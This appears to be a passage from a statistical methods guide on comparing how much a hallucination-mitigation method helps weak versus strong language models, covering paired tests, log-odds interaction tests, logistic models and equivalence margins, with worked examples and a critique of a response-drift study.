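Every model should get the same amount of tuning, both with and without the method. This means trying the same number of settings each time and choosing the final ones on articles outside the test. A recipe developed on a small model, as in *TrueBrief*, may do badly on a large one just because nobody adjusted it.

The test also needs room for every model to improve. A test can be saturated for strong models but still work well for weak ones. A harder test can give strong models that room if it measures the same ability.

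Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, and a larger test doesn't remove that variation. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark covering twelve languages, advises repeating training with several random seeds before claiming a gain of a few points. In the F-DPO study, the hallucination rate of Llama-3.2-1B varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. That is small next to a weak model's gain of 12 points, but if a strong model's rate varied as much, one lucky run could account for most of a one-point gain.

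Human annotators should label a sample of outputs for hallucinations from all four groups (weak and strong models, with and without the method). Detector errors can make the method seem to help strong models less, even when researchers measure gains in log-odds.

Finally, the researchers should report the length of the summaries, the number of refusals, and how much of each article's important content the summaries cover. A separate test of general ability is also worth running. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* gives four examples from MMStar, a test of image understanding, in which the original models answered correctly and the mitigation methods introduced errors, such as miscounting a crowd. A hallucination score would not reveal these errors, although chosen examples can't show how often they happen.

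When models refuse or give other unusable answers, it helps to calculate the results in more than one way. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, compared prompts that ask language models to sort scanned documents into 16 categories. One model, Mistral 7B, gave unusable answers for 2,771 of 38,377 documents. Larson and Leach first counted such answers as errors, then recalculated the results without the affected documents. No conclusion changed, though one gain for another model, Qwen 3 32B, shrank from 1.28 points to 0.79.

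### Significant in one model, not in the other

Finding a significant gain in a weak model but not in a strong one doesn't show that a method helps the strong one less. Researchers often make this mistake when they test the method separately on each model. Gelman and Stern (2006) explained that even a large change in significance can correspond to a small, non-significant difference between the effects. The mistake is especially easy to make near a ceiling, where a strong model often has too few failures for its gain to reach significance.

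The blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* illustrates the point with two experiments, each with a standard error of 10. One estimates an effect of 25, which is significant (p = 0.012), and the other estimates an effect of 10, which isn't. The difference between the effects is 15, barely larger than its standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

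The same thing can happen with results that look even further apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most people would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would find convincing. If the two p-values come from identical experiments, the results differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

A psychology study shows how the error arises with yes-or-no data. People tend to choose a safe option more often when a choice is described in terms of gains than when the same choice is described in terms of losses. Costa and colleagues reported that this framing effect is weaker in a foreign language. In their first experiment, they tested each group separately and found a clear effect among people reading in their native Spanish and a borderline one among those reading in English. Wickelmaier (2015), in *On not testing the foreign-language effect*, reanalyzed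 their data. The gain wording multiplied the odds of choosing the safe option by 4.10 in Spanish and by 2.05 in English. But the ratio of the two effects was 2.00, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 5.72, so the data were compatible with equal effects, or even a stronger effect in English. The intervals for the other four experiments also included a ratio of 1.

The error is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies in which researchers could ask whether a treatment affected males and females differently. Only 29% tested the difference between the effects. The rest most often compared the conclusions from separate tests.

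Hallucination studies can be misread in the same way. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) tried several mitigation methods on three models that misread images containing misleading words. A prompt warning about such words cut hallucinations on the easier images by 91.0% in Qwen3-VL, 85.6% in InternVL and 57.5% in Gemma. The study tested each method against the same model's baseline, which is the right way to test whether the prompt helped that model. Researchers would need to test the difference between the models' improvements to show that it helped Gemma less.

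### Comparing verdicts on the same articles

Before comparing two gains, researchers need to measure each one as precisely as they can. Testing on the same articles with and without the method usually helps. Suppose a strong model summarizes 1,000 articles and 20 of the summaries contain hallucinations. With the method, 14 of those 20 no longer do, but four others now do, leaving ten.

An analysis that treats the two runs as separate samples uses only the drop from 20 failures to ten. The standard test for two proportions gives p = 0.07, so the gain isn't significant. McNemar's exact test, introduced earlier, uses only the 18 articles whose verdicts changed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls such changes "fixes" and "breaks", and here there were 14 fixes and four breaks. If the method had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur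 about 3% of the time, so p = 0.03 and the gain is significant.

The advantage depends on how many verdicts change. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true gain that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable gain = 2.80 × √(share of verdicts that change / number of items)

In one comparison from that study, 35 of 200 verdicts changed, so the test could reliably detect only gains of 8.3 points or more. For the strong model above, 18 of 1,000 verdicts changed, which lowers that limit to 1.2 points. The observed gain of 1.0 points was still significant, because the limit is the true gain that the test would reliably detect, and smaller observed gains can also reach significance. If the true gain were 1.0 points, the paired test would have about a 65% chance of detecting it, compared with 44% for the unpaired test.

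### Testing the difference between two gains

The counts of fixes and breaks also give a simple interaction test. Dividing fixes by breaks gives the factor by which the method improves the odds of a sound summary on a given article. Taking the logarithm puts the effect on the log-odds scale. The researchers then subtract one model's result from the other's:

difference = ln(weak fixes / weak breaks) − ln(strong fixes / strong breaks)

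The standard error is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. This assumes that the two models' results are independent, which is only approximately true if both summarize the same articles.

Suppose the method produces 180 fixes and 56 breaks in a weak model, cutting its hallucinated summaries from 300 to 176 out of 1,000. In a strong model, it produces nine fixes and four breaks, cutting them from 20 to 15. The gain is highly significant for the weak model but not significant for the strong one (p = 0.27).

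The log-odds effect is 1.17 for the weaker model and 0.81 for the strong one, a difference of 0.36 with a standard error of 0.62. The 95% interval runs from −0.86 to 1.57, so the method's effect on the strong model may be much smaller, the same, or larger. Most of the uncertainty comes from the strong model having only four breaks and nine fixes, so a larger test would have to produce more of those.

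With more data, the same test can show that a ceiling is not responsible for a smaller gain. Larson and Leach used it to study a prompt with category definitions written for their main collection of documents. The prompt raised the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick by 6.17 points on that collection, but by only 0.50 points on a second collection from other sources. Accuracy was already about 20 points higher on the second collection, so a ceiling was a plausible explanation for the smaller gain.

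But the main collection had 3,654 fixes and 1,285 breaks, while the second had 24 and 19. The gain on the second collection was far from significant, and that result alone would not have shown whether the prompt worked less well there or the collection was just too small. Comparing the two collections showed that the log-odds effect was 0.81 smaller on the second, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.42. So the prompt did help less there, probably because its definitions described filing habits peculiar to the main collection.

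### A logistic model for the whole study

A study with many models, articles and training runs needs a way to analyze them together. A logistic model does this by predicting the log-odds of a hallucination from several terms:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = aₘ + b × T + c × T × S + uᵢ

Here p is the probability that model m hallucinates on article i. T is 1 when the model uses the method and 0 when it doesn't. S is 1 for strong models and 0 for weak ones. The terms have the following meanings:

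- **aₘ** is the model's baseline, its log-odds of hallucination on a typical article without the method. Strong models have lower values.
- **b** is the effect of the method on weak models. A negative value means fewer hallucinations.
- **c** is the interaction, the extra change in strong models. If b is negative, a positive c means that the method helps strong models less, and a c of zero means that it helps both groups equally.
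- **uᵢ** is the difficulty of the article, which is high for articles that make most models hallucinate.

If we ignore article difficulty for now, the weak model's fall from 30% to 17.6% gives b = −0.70. The strong model's fall from 2% to 1.5% is a change of −0.29 in log-odds, so the interaction c is +0.40. The method halves the weak model's odds but reduces the strong model's only to three-quarters of their original value.

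Accounting for article difficulty makes the method's estimated effect larger. For the weak model, the effect was 1.17 when calculated from fixes and breaks, but only 0.70 when calculated from totals. Both are correct, but the first is the change in log-odds on a given article and the second is the change across all articles together. The totals combine articles that the model almost never gets wrong with others that it often does, and this mixing always pulls the overall change in log-odds toward zero. Researchers should therefore never compare an effect calculated from fixes and breaks in one model with one calculated from totals in another.

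Articles can differ greatly in difficulty. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used a similar logistic model to study how AI models give in to pressure from users, and found that differences between test items made up 45% of the variation that the other terms left unexplained. Leaving out a term for each item also makes comparisons less precise. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions. With a term for each subject but not for each question, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, about the same as in a paired test.

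Using a single coefficient c also avoids testing every weak model against every strong one. In Mandujano Reyes's data, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly, but only three did after correcting for the number of tests.

The formula above assumes that the method has the same effect on every weak model and the same effect on every strong one. The F-DPO results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Adding a term wₘ × T fixes this by letting the effect differ between models. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, similarly let the effect of how finely a model splits words into tokens vary by model. Some models showed opposite effects, which a single shared coefficient would have averaged toward zero.

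Including wₘ makes the uncertainty in c depend on the number of models as well as the number of articles. Without it, 100,000 summaries from one weak and one strong model could produce a very narrow interval around c. That interval would be accurate for those two models but would provide almost no evidence about strong models in general. Even a fairly broad sample has limits. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, found a consistent pattern in 12 models from five providers, but its author declined to extend the result to untested model families.

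### Showing that two gains are about equal

A nonsignificant interaction doesn't show that a method helps weak and strong models equally, since the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Evidence of equality requires an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the procedure for psychologists. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible, and then test whether the true difference could exceed it in either direction. If they can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they conclude that the effects are equivalent. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions.

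A narrow confidence interval can show that any benefit from a method is small. Larson and Leach also tried a prompt with general category definitions, which changed Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on the main collection by 0.16 points. The 95% interval excluded any gain above 0.40 points. On the second collection, with 1,001 documents, the intervals were several times wider, and Larson and Leach declined to treat the failure to detect an effect there as evidence of no effect.

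Near a ceiling, a poorly chosen margin can make an equivalence test meaningless. Suppose researchers treat any change under 5 points as negligible and test a model with a 2% hallucination rate. Even a method that removed every hallucination would gain only 2 points and count as having no meaningful effect. In the example with 14 fixes and four breaks, the method halved the number of hallucinations, and the 90% interval for the gain runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The same data would show both a significant improvement and "equivalence" to no improvement. The margin is also poor at detecting harm, since a method that tripled the hallucination rate to 6% would still fall within it.

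*Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* gives a formula for converting a margin in percentage points to a change in odds. A rise of 5 percentage points multiplies the odds of hallucination by 1.26 at a baseline of 30% and by 3.7 at a baseline of 2%.

This problem also arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (White, Quartagno and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which treatment fails in 24 of 400 patients on the new drug and 20 of 400 on the old one. The increase is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 4.2, so the new drug passes if the limit is an increase of 5 points. But if the researchers had described the same limit as a doubling of the risk, from 5% to 10%, the drug would have failed, because the estimated risk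 ratio is 1.20 and its interval reaches 2.14.

Real trials have had the same problem. In *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024) rescaled the margins in 48 analyses to match the observed event rates. Ten claims of non-inferiority no longer held. In the CLASP IID trial, the researchers had expected 25% of the control patients to have a bad outcome and chose a margin of 15 percentage points. Only 4.8% of those patients had a bad outcome, so the rescaled margin was 2.9 points. The data could not rule out an increase of 5.1 points, which is larger than that margin.

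White and colleagues recommend stating the margin's scale in advance and planning how the margin will change if the baseline differs from what was expected. When researchers compare a method's strength in weak and strong models, they should apply the margin to the difference in relative reduction or log-odds. Point gains are unsuitable here too, because gains of 12.4 and 1.0 points differ by more than 5 points even when the method halves the odds in both models.

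A sensible margin can require a very large test. Suppose researchers would treat the method's effects on the odds as equal if they differed by a factor of less than 1.5. If the weak model has 180 fixes and 56 breaks per 1,000 articles and the strong model has 14 fixes and 4 breaks, they would need about 18,000 articles for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, assuming the true effects are equal. On a harder test that produced five times as many fixes and breaks in the strong model, they would need about 4,600.

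### Does the trap apply to the response-drift study?

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, used equivalence tests to compare AI models. They had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, for agreement with an expert's reference answer. They then converted the ratings to a deviation score from 0% (perfect agreement) to 100% (the worst possible). Eight models scored between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairs of these models were equivalent within a margin of 5 points, and 24 pairs were equivalent within 3 points.

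Aledhari and colleagues call these eight the "ceiling" models, which is misleading because they had the worst scores. The other two, Claude and Gemini, scored 47.0% and 49.4%. The trap doesn't apply here because the eight were about 20 points from the worst possible score and almost 80 from the best, so the limits of the scale did not force their scores to within 5 points of each other.

The margin has other weaknesses. It is wider than the 2.9-point spread among the eight models. Aledhari and colleagues say they set it in advance, but they justify it by comparing it with the much larger gap between the eight models and the other two, and they presumably learned of that gap from the results.

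The reported test also doesn't seem to match the published intervals. Aledhari and colleagues name Welch's t-test, which treats the two models' scores as independent. With that test, the 90% interval for the 2.9-point gap between Llama and Qwen would reach about 6.7 points, so the pair should have failed. A paired test could explain the result, because the eight models' scores on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.90, which would lower the upper limit to about 4.2 points. Either way, the study compares the models' scores and doesn't show whether a mitigation method would help them equally.

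### Which conclusion does each result permit?

The table's conclusions depend on the researchers having tuned the models equally, repeated the training, and checked the detector by hand. With only one or two models in each group, the conclusions apply only to those models.

| Result in the strong models | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| No detectable gain, with a wide interval | The study can't tell whether the method works on them | Whether a larger or harder test would show a gain |
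| No detectable gain, with an interval that excludes even a small relative reduction | The method does little for them on this test | Whether it would fix errors that this test doesn't produce |
| Smaller gain in points | The method prevents fewer hallucinations per 1,000 outputs | Whether it is any less effective, since less headroom alone could produce this result |
| Smaller gain in log-odds, with an interaction interval that excludes zero | The method improves their odds by a smaller factor on this test | Whether the relative reduction is also smaller, and whether the remaining errors are harder to fix |
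| Smaller gain on a harder test with ample room, in both log-odds and relative reduction | The method helps them less on this kind of task, and the ceiling is not the reason | Whether the cause is the training examples, the teacher, earlier training or something else |
| Difference in log-odds inside a margin set in advance | The method improves the odds about equally in weak and strong models | Whether the strong models' smaller point gain is worth the cost |
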